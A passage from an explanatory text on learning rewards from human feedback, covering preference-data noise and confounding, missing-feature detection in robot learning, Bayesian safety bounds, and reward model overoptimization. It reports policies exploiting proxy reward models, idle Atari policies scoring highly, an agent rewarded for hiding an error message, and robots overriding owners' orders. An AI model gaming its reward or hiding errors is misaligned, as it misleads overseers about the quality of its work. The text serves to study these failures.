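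People also change their minds without learning anything new. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent if they had first called it "much better" and 59 per cent if they had called it "slightly better".

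Some verdicts change on relabelling even without new information, so if 35 per cent change when evaluators get fuller information, the information may have had no effect. The developer needs a control group. She can split the sample at random, relabel one half with the extra information and the other half without it, and compare how many verdicts change. With about 360 pairs in each half, she would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 32 to 42 per cent. The direction of the changes also matters. If evaluators had missed errors, the new votes should move away from the answers that contain them.

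Evaluators should not see their old verdicts during the check. In the swapping experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, 39 of 50 annotators noticed none of their four swaps. People who accept a swapped verdict as their own may also stand by an old verdict just because it is on the screen.

In existing datasets, the same person seldom rates the same answer twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, so even the control half of this comparison is rarely possible. They found 44 inconsistent repeat ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and classified 25 as cases in which the person had no real opinion and 14 as opinions formed while answering. In such cases, extra information may create a preference instead of correcting a mistaken one.

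Giving annotators more time might help too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of answers and found that they often rejected an answer without finishing it. They re-read earlier text in 54 per cent of trials, and re-reading was associated with greater agreement. But the annotators chose how carefully to read, so the association could reflect differences between people or between pairs. To measure the effect of time, a developer would have to assign extra time at random.

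### When people choose their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference learning as a problem of causal inference. Each person would give some verdict on every possible prompt and pair of answers, but a dataset contains only her verdicts on the texts she saw. They list three conditions under which the recorded votes can stand in for the missing ones:

- Consistency. The recorded vote is the one the person would give on exactly that prompt and pair. This fails if, for example, the order of the answers affects her vote and the dataset doesn't record it.
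- Unconfoundedness. The texts a person sees are unrelated to how she would vote on any given text.
- Positivity. Every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing.

If all three hold, the vote among people who saw a pair is, on average, what the vote would have been if everyone had judged it.

Unconfoundedness can easily fail when people write their own prompts, as it does with the medical experts. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts. Technical questions make up 90 per cent of what experts ask and 10 per cent of what other users ask. Whatever the question, experts prefer the answer with jargon 80 per cent of the time, and other users prefer it 20 per cent of the time.

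| Votes for the answer with jargon | Technical questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate answers to their own questions | 74% | 26% |
| Users rate answers to randomly assigned questions | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, experts cast 90 per cent of the votes on technical questions, so 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 per cent of those votes favour jargon. A reward model trained on these votes learns that jargon is better for technical questions, although nobody's taste depends on the type of question. The votes alone can't reveal this mistake, because they would look the same if all users had identical tastes and wanted jargon mainly in technical answers.

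The model will predict votes well as long as the same kinds of people keep asking the same kinds of questions. It will fail if a hospital offers the chatbot to patients, who ask technical questions about their own diagnoses and mostly dislike jargon.

Positivity can't hold literally for text, because nobody will ever see most of the answers a model could write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with latent positivity, which requires only that every combination of relevant features, such as topic, tone and correctness, has some chance of appearing. They also need latent sufficiency, which requires the features to include everything that affects the reward. Votes on one answer then carry over to any other answer with the same features. In practice the reward model has to learn the features from the data, and it may pick up some that merely accompany the ones people care about.

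### Features that occur together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two relevant features are correlated. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons without including the scores in the input. They tested the models on new pairs of the same kind, and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

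| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar pairs would barely notice the problem. When one answer is better in both respects, any positive weights predict the right winner, so only conflicting pairs reveal how much each feature matters. If the differences in the two features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

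1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The share of conflicting pairs is 50 per cent when the correlation ρ is 0, but only 14 per cent when ρ is 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, which gives 28 per cent. More data can make up for a shortage of conflicting pairs, but not for their absence.

A second experiment studied missing combinations and differences between raters together. It used HH-RLHF, where annotators judged ordinary requests by helpfulness and attempts to elicit harmful content by harmlessness. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the other criterion in each case. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the share of training comparisons in which the criterion matched the type of prompt, and gave every model the criterion that applied.

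The basic model received the criterion as an extra input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each criterion, and its training penalised internal features that made the criterion easy to guess. The table gives accuracy on mismatched comparisons, such as those where responses to an ordinary request are judged by harmlessness.

| Matched share of training data | Basic model | Adversarial model |
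|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

Without mismatched training data, the adversarial model scored higher than the basic one on matched comparisons (68.4 per cent against 64.1) but slightly lower on mismatched ones. When 10 per cent of the training data was mismatched, its accuracy on mismatched comparisons rose by 5.4 points. This suggests that a better design can make use of a few unusual combinations but can't do without them. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be with real raters, because the mismatched labels were synthetic and the models were given a criterion that developers usually can't observe.

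### Checking who rates what

A developer can look for confounding by sending a random sample of prompts to raters who didn't write them. In the medical example, people who wrote the technical questions would choose jargon 74 per cent of the time, and randomly assigned raters 50 per cent. With about 60 votes in each group, the developer would detect that gap four times out of five, but detecting a gap between 55 and 50 per cent as reliably would require nearly 1,600 in each. Random assignment prevents experts from dominating the votes on technical questions, but raters can still disagree, and the fit still combines their votes by Borda count.

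Ratings from authors and random raters can also differ because the random raters don't know what the author wanted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged whether a chatbot should use personal information about them when answering their own past questions. A stranger would be a poor judge of that, so random assignment can solve the problem of unrecorded traits but create evaluators who miss something important.

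Recording raters' traits, such as their expertise and purpose, helps separate the two explanations. If expert authors vote like randomly assigned experts, expertise probably explains the gap. If the two groups still differ, the cause may be another trait or the authors' private knowledge of what they wanted. A developer who can't record a trait can at best bound its possible influence.

The developer can use the same records for a simple check for missing combinations, by listing the traits and features that might matter and counting how often each pair occurs together. In a table of HH-RLHF's original labels, with the two criteria as rows and the two types of prompt as columns, two of the four cells would be empty. Counting every complete combination is impractical, because 20 yes-or-no features have about a million, but the tables for all pairs of features have only 760 cells in total.

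If a combination never occurs in 10,000 randomly sampled comparisons, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its true frequency is below about 0.03 per cent. Counting combinations can't reveal a gap in a feature that nobody listed. As training continues, the policy may also start producing combinations that were rare in the sample.

### Editing one feature at a time

Developers often use regression to estimate which features raters like. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, with votes from 102 researchers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation counts was associated with a 3.5 percentage point drop in an answer's chance of winning, with the diversity of its sources, its length and other features held fixed. They checked that these features were not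 too strongly correlated to separate, and stress that the results are not causal.

*Search Arena* (2025) found the opposite pattern among users of search-based chatbots, who generally preferred answers with more citations. Citations that supported a claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users seem to have rewarded citations without checking them. The two studies differ in their raters, their questions and the features they controlled for, and the regressions can't show which of these differences explains the opposite results.

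Editing one answer in a pair gives more direct evidence. The developer changes one feature, leaves the rest alone, and measures how the votes change. Hou and colleagues tried this with four language models as judges and 169 pairs of answers from a second dataset. They altered only the list of references in one answer of each pair.

Falsifying the publication years or shuffling the words in the titles lowered preference for the edited answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links so that they no longer matched the titles lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges could not open the links. They also penalised plausible but wrong past years more than future years, which is odd if they were checking whether the references were valid.

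Planting errors in this way also tests whether evaluators notice the errors they would care about. If their votes hardly change when someone adds such an error, they are probably missing it. These results apply to language models, which developers often use in place of human raters. Human raters in both datasets had access to the cited sources, so they might react more strongly to a wrong link.

How the developer produces the pair matters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that the same chatbot wrote with and without access to a user's personal information. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7 per cent of the time and the other 41.9 per cent, with the rest ties. But the chatbot wrote each answer from scratch, so the two could also differ in length, tone or accuracy, and the result can't be attributed to the personal details alone.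 Some features, such as completeness and length, are hard to separate even by careful editing, because a more complete answer is usually longer.

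## How can a learner notice that none of its hypotheses fits?

A developer can edit or count only the features they have thought of. Similarly, a robot that learns from demonstrations, orders or corrections usually weighs a fixed list of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. If the person cares about something that isn't on the list, every reward the robot considers is wrong, and it picks the one that best fits the person's behaviour. That behaviour may still contain signs that the list is incomplete.

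### Orders that no reward explains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose owner gives it an order at every step. The owner knows what she wants but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her reward from her orders so far and takes the action that scores best on that estimate, even if she ordered a different one. Its obedience is the probability that it carries out an order. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it gets, on average, by choosing its own action than by following the order.

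If the robot's model is right, it can serve its owner better by sometimes disobeying her. It can infer her reward more accurately from many orders than from any single one, so it can correct her mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys.

A missing feature can reverse this. Suppose a robot serves small, medium and large coffees, and its only features are the amounts of coffee and milk. Each is scored −1, 0 and 1 for the three sizes, using scores from a counterexample by Milli and colleagues. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so large is best if the two weights have a positive sum, and small is best if the sum is negative. No weights make medium the single best choice. The owner orders medium on most days because it fits the cup holder in her car, and large when she is tired. The best-fitting weights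 have a positive sum, so the robot serves a large coffee every day and treats the medium orders as mistakes.

An unnecessary feature does much less harm. A robot that also tracks the colour of the cup can give colour a weight of zero, so the true reward is still among its candidates and the robot will learn it given enough orders. In simulations, robots with surplus features were more obedient than a robot with the exact list of features, and they still reached the maximum advantage. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and their advantage could turn negative, meaning that their owners would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

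Milli and colleagues use a property of maximum likelihood to detect missing features. An estimate from a single order always makes that order the best action, if any weighting of the features can. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate from each order alone would lead to the same action. If the share of orders that pass is clearly below 100 per cent, the list of features is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying.

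The test of this check used ten actions per step and a true reward that put random weights on ten features. Robots with the check got more reward than robots without it when features were missing, and the same amount when no features were missing.

However, the check rarely detects when only a few features are missing. If the robot knows only one feature, just two of the ten actions can be best, those with the most and the least of it, so most orders will fail the check. With nine features, each of the ten actions is best under some weighting, barring exact coincidences. (Similarly, three points in a plane form a triangle, and each corner is the furthest point in some direction.) So a robot that lacked only one of the ten features would pass every time. Milli and colleagues advise developers to include too many features rather than too few, but this also weakens the check, much as longer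 lists of options made errors in the choice set harder to notice.

The check can also raise false alarms. An owner who cares only about size may order a medium coffee by mistake, so the check works best when such mistakes are rare.

### Reading the noise level as a warning

In Steinhardt and Evans's example, Alice put off her paper, and the simpler analysis eventually explained her whole record as heavy noise. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) treat a high noise level as a warning that the list of rewards is wrong, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

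Their robot arm carries cups from a shelf to a table, and people teach it by guiding the arm by hand. It considers three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The method has three steps:

1. For a given weighting of the features, define the cost of a movement as the weighted sum of its features. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of a demonstration, with minus the cost in place of Q and 1,500 sampled movements as the alternatives.
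2. Calculate this for 19 weightings and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and update the belief over all 171 combinations.
3. Find the most probable β for each weighting. If it is below a threshold for all of them, conclude that no weighting explains the demonstration.

Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. Under a given weighting, raising β from zero makes the demonstration more likely only if the demonstration scores better than the average alternative. If it scores no better than average under any weighting, β stays near zero for all of them. The weightings must all have the same magnitude, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave the demonstration's probability unchanged. The threshold for treating β as too low has no natural value, and Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated movements.

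Twelve people gave one demonstration each in four situations.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Single demonstrations | All twelve together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β in 10 of 12 | Correct weighting, β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every weighting | Even more weight on low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some high β for "avoid the laptop", others low | Low β, leaning towards "avoid the laptop" |
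| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Correct weighting, fairly high β |

The results in the first two rows were as hoped. In the third, some movements that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot assigned high confidence to the wrong feature. In the fourth, the robot had the right feature but modeled incorrectly how people would use it. The lowest-cost movement drops the cup to table height at once and keeps it there, while most people lowered it gradually.

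### Learning less from a puzzling correction

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot's arm away from her body while it carries a cup. The push also changes the cup's height, and a robot whose hypotheses account for height but not for people learns to carry cups closer to the table.

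A full calculation over all weightings and noise levels would take too long during a push, so the robot uses a short cut. It compares the actual push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joints and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 25. If the woman pushes almost straight down, the gentlest equivalent push might have a squared strength of 24, which gives β̂ = 3.5. If she pushes mostly sideways, the same change in height might have needed only 1, which gives β̂ = 0.15. Such an inefficient way to lower the cup suggests that she wanted something else.

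To turn β̂ into a probability p that the known features explain a push, the experimenters asked 12 people to correct one specified feature each. They then calculated β̂ for robots that knew that feature and for robots that didn't. It was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature (p-value 0.0017). The robot updates its weights by

new weights = old weights − α × p × (change in the features),

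where α sets the speed of learning. The standard method assumes p = 1. At p = 0 the robot ignores the push.

Another 12 participants then compared the two methods in four tasks, two of which required correcting a feature missing from the robot's model. In those two, the new method had significantly lower regret, measured as the gap between the features of the actual and the desired movement (p = 0.001), and the learned weights moved around less (p = 0.0025). When the model included the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted.

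The survey result is unsurprising, because ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot the missing feature. The tasks also suited the method well. The experimenters told participants exactly what to correct, and the corrections involved height and cup angle, which were both part of the calibration.

Bobu and colleagues concede that their approach can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model. In the demonstrations near the table, for example, β was low because of people's style of movement. They also see a fundamental problem with very flexible sets of rewards, which nearly always contain one that explains a single demonstration. In that case, only many varied demonstrations can show that no one reward explains them all.

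### Comparing simulated behaviour with the record

A low β can also mean that a person doesn't care much either way. Posterior predictive checking, a standard method in Bayesian statistics, can help distinguish this from a poor fit because it tests for patterns in what the model treats as noise.

Suppose a courier can take a short road or a longer one, and the short road saves five minutes. In 40 trips she takes it 24 times. The learner's only feature is time, so with β = 1 the log-odds of taking the short road are 5w, where w is the value of a minute. The best fit is w = ln(24/16)/5, or about 0.08. In fact she avoids the short road on many mornings because children walk along it to school. The check works as follows:

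1. Draw a value of w from the posterior.
2. Simulate 40 trips by a Boltzmann-rational courier with that value.
3. Calculate a chosen statistic from the simulated trips.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

The total number of trips on the short road can't test the model, because the learner chose w to match it and the simulations will centre on about 24 whether or not the model is right. The difference between morning and afternoon trips is a better statistic. Suppose the courier took the short road on 6 of 20 mornings and 18 of 20 afternoons, a difference of 12. The model has no term for the time of day, so the simulated differences average zero whatever the value of w, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Fewer than one simulated record in a thousand has a difference of 12 or more in either direction,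 so no value of w can explain the courier's behaviour.

With 10 mornings and 14 afternoons, about a quarter of the simulated records would show at least as large a difference, so the check would find nothing. The same would happen if the analyst compared weekdays with weekends and the courier behaved the same way on both. Passing is therefore evidence only about the chosen statistic. The check is also somewhat lenient because it tests the posterior on the same trips used to fit it. Testing on trips kept out of the fit reduces this problem.

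A failure can help the analyst work out what to look for. The gap between mornings and afternoons suggests a cause that changes during the day, which could be the schoolchildren or a habit of buying breakfast on the longer road. The analyst would have to ask the courier, or observe her during the school holidays, to find out which.

White's information matrix test, which missed the habit in the canteen, doesn't require the analyst to choose a statistic. It compares two measures of information, the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak and the average squared slope of each observation's contribution there. A gap between them too large to be sampling error is evidence of misspecification.

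For the courier, both are 0.6 × 0.4 × 5² = 6 per trip, so the test misses this problem too. It treats all 40 trips as identical because the short road always saves five minutes. If the time saved varied from trip to trip, the test could detect some errors, such as her responding less to long delays than the model predicts. But it still wouldn't use the time of day unless the analyst added it to the model.

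### Bounding how bad a policy could be

Even if several rewards fit the data, a policy may be safe under all of them. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) proposes checking this before deployment. For example, a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed would draw many rewards from the posterior and calculate how much its policy would lose under each one compared with the best policy for that reward. It would then report a high percentile of those losses.

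With 1,000 independent draws, the 950th smallest loss estimates the 95th percentile. Brown and Niekum's formula uses the 961st instead, to give 95 per cent confidence that the estimate is not below the true percentile. This adjustment accounts only for the randomness of the draws. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a noise level the analyst sets in advance.

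They tested the bound in a driving simulator with one 100-step demonstration of safe driving. The reward features recorded the car's lane and whether it was in a collision. They compared the bound with a simpler one that assumes the worst possible weights.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
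| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The bound from the posterior ranked the three policies correctly, but the worst-case bound rated the safe driver as the most dangerous because her use of the lanes differed most from the demonstration. A wrong list of features could cause the same error in the posterior bound. Without the collision feature, every sampled reward would depend on lanes alone, and a driver who tries to hit other cars could look safer than one who avoids them.

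Assuming the wrong noise level can also make the bound too low. In a grid-world test, the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time. When the analyst assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator (β = 50), the bound often fell below the true loss. Values of β between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds, but an analyst with only a few demonstrations may not know which value to use.

### Policies that do nothing

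*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to Atari games, where the learner sees only the screen. A neural network learned 64 features from 12 ranked demonstrations. The learner kept these features fixed and drew 200,000 weightings of them from the posterior, using the Bradley–Terry model for the rankings. For each policy, it reported the average predicted return and the 5th percentile as a lower bound.

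One policy in the experiment never presses a button. In some games this keeps the player alive until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps, so the policy scores highly under a reward that gives a little for each step.

| Game and policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
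| Seaquest, trained player | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the average return was misleading, but the lower bound showed that the idle policy was bad. The sampled rewards gave similar returns for the demonstrations but widely varying returns for a game in which nothing happens. In Seaquest, their returns for the idle policy were also similar, but wrongly high. At least 95 per cent of the sampled rewards gave it a return of 842.5 or more, over 30 times the trained player's lower bound.

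In Breakout, the bound made an excellent policy look riskier than a useless one. The best demonstration had scored only 32 points, so a policy that scored 401 was far outside what the learner had seen. A low bound can therefore indicate unfamiliar behaviour as well as bad behaviour.

More rankings corrected both errors. After the experimenters added one ranked example of idle play in Seaquest, the idle policy's lower bound fell to −578.2. In Breakout, one ranked example from each of the two policies raised the good policy's bound to 289.1 and lowered the idle one's to −13.5. The learner had lacked data about idle play. Its features must already have contained enough information to tell idle play from real play, since they stayed the same.

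Extra rankings wouldn't help if the necessary feature were missing. Suppose the hospital robot's features describe the speed and smoothness of a lift but not the pressure on the patient's ribs. A painful lift and a gentle one with the same speed and smoothness would receive the same return from every sampled reward, and so the same bound. More draws would only estimate that bound more precisely. If a nurse ranked the gentle lift higher, the posterior wouldn't change either, because every candidate reward gives either ranking a probability of one half. The robot could detect the problem only by noticing that nurses consistently preferred one of two lifts it considered identical, which is a simple form of predictive check.

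Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior properly and the rankings are accurate. They leave detecting missing features to future work.

Some newer methods detect a related problem, in which the robot has a feature but the demonstrations provide too little information about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that a feature varies little across demonstrations if people consistently optimise it. When a feature varies widely, their robot tells people it is unsure about that feature and requests demonstrations that address it. In a simulation and a user study with a real arm, these requests recovered the reward significantly better than random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which comparisons to show people. Both methods need to measure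 how much a feature varies, so neither can ask about a feature the robot doesn't have.

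## Why can a reward model pass its tests and still mislead?

Before using a reward model, developers usually test it on comparisons held out of its training. Its held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it scores the answer people preferred higher than the other. This measures how the model performs on the kinds of answers in the test set. Training a policy on the reward model then pushes the policy toward the answers that score highest, which may be rare in the test set or missing from it.

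Suppose one in every 1,000 of a chatbot's answers is bad, but the reward model scores these bad answers above all the others. A random pair of answers contains a bad one about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the reward model ranks 80 per cent of the other pairs correctly, the bad answers lower its accuracy only to 79.84 per cent. In a test with 10,000 pairs, sampling error is about ±0.8 points, so the drop would be too small to notice.

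The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If one answer in a thousand is bad, the chance that at least one of the n is bad is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and whenever that happens, a bad answer gets the highest score. Best-of-n also moves the policy away from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of this drift, is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

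| Answers sampled | Drift | Chance of selecting a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With a drift penalty of weight τ, the ideal policy gives each answer a new probability proportional to

old probability × exp(score / τ).

If the bad answers score 3 points above the rest, they make up 2 per cent of the policy's output at τ = 1, 29 per cent at τ = 0.5 and 96 per cent at τ = 0.3. The reward model and its held-out accuracy are the same in all three cases. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats RLHF as this kind of reweighting and argues that it can amplify errors in the learned reward.

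The coverage condition in the guarantees rules this out by requiring the comparisons to include the kinds of answer the trained policy will produce. Coverage therefore depends on the policy as well as the data, so the same dataset can cover the starting policy well but the trained policy badly.

### True reward can fall while the score rises

Measuring this effect with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90 per cent of these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

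The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold score R, measured from the starting policy, followed

- R = d(a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. Beyond d = 4, the policy scores lower than the one it started from.

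Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss hold up equally well under optimisation. Held-out tests therefore have some value, at least when the test answers come from the same starting policy that the developer then optimises.

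Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with proxy scores 4 points above the mean then have gold scores 2 points above it on average, and those with proxy scores 8 points above have gold scores 4 points above. The gold score keeps rising, half as fast as the proxy score.

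*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a drift of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

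σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that drifts by K can gain at most σ√(2K), however much its developer knows. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so they can at most learn from the data which of those 2pM is best. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most roughly σ√(2 ln N), and here N is about 2pM.

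Once K passes about ln(pM), further drift can't raise the ceiling on the gain. The theorem explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. The gain falls only if the reward model is also wrong about answers that the comparisons left out.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, the best gold score from best-of-n sampling fitted a line in √(ln M) almost perfectly (R² = 0.992) but fitted a line in M badly (0.571). A line in ln M fitted nearly as well as the first (0.990), so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent.

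Both studies used a reward model to supply the "true" reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want, so real policies may do worse than the curves suggest.

### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts, most of which have one right answer and three wrong ones. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Across the models, benchmark scores and average test results had a correlation of 0.87.

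The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less reliably. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores indicated worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, either because they started from a different model than the policy did or because they were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model within their own setup instead of downloading the model.

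Part of the difference may come from how far each method searches. Picking the best of 16 answers produces a drift of only 1.84, and in the example with one bad answer in 1,000, it selects a bad answer 1.6 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning usually drifts much further.

Other researchers have designed benchmarks to better predict how trained policies perform. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation among policies trained with 17 reward models, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60 per cent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation for its own benchmark than for others. These results suggest that a benchmark close to the intended use can help, but they come from the benchmarks' designers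 and apply to the policies and tasks those designers chose.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and used each to train the same starting policy under the same conditions.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
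| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Reward during training | Rose steadily | Rose steadily |
| Quality of the trained policy | Improved | Collapsed |

A reward model might prefer a sympathetic reply for an unsound reason, such as its use of bullet points. The verdict is correct, but a policy trained on that reward can learn to add bullet points to everything. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the benchmark, while the share of verdicts that were correct for sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

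The second result needs confirmation. It is based on a handful of reward models, including some that Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to give sound reasons. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them. The check also doesn't work on ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

### Fresh scores during training

A more direct check is to sample answers from the policy at intervals during training and ask people, or a stronger model, to judge them. Lai and colleagues used a similar method, periodically running the policy on outside tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and found the collapse, which the reward curve alone did not show.

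Fresh samples work well because optimisation makes a rare error common. In the best-of-1,000 example, a developer who inspects three of the selected answers has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a bad one. She would need to inspect about 3,000 answers from the starting policy to have the same chance. Small, widespread losses of quality are harder to find. If a policy's win rate against an earlier version drops from 50 to 45 per cent, the developer needs about 780 votes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

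However, the judges must be able to recognise the error. An evaluator who rewarded an agent for hiding an error message will approve of the same trick in a fresh sample. A stronger language model may miss the same errors as the reward model, particularly if their training data was similar.

Developers can also use the fresh judgements to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds. In each round the policy gains (d/k)(a − b × ln(d/k)), so k rounds add up to

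d(a − b × ln d + b × ln k).

Using k rounds instead of one adds b × d × ln k to the gold score. With b = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds add about 1.4. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

### Drift from the starting policy

Drift is easy to monitor because it requires no new judgements. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it predicted fairly well where the gold score would peak for a single optimisation method. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same drift.

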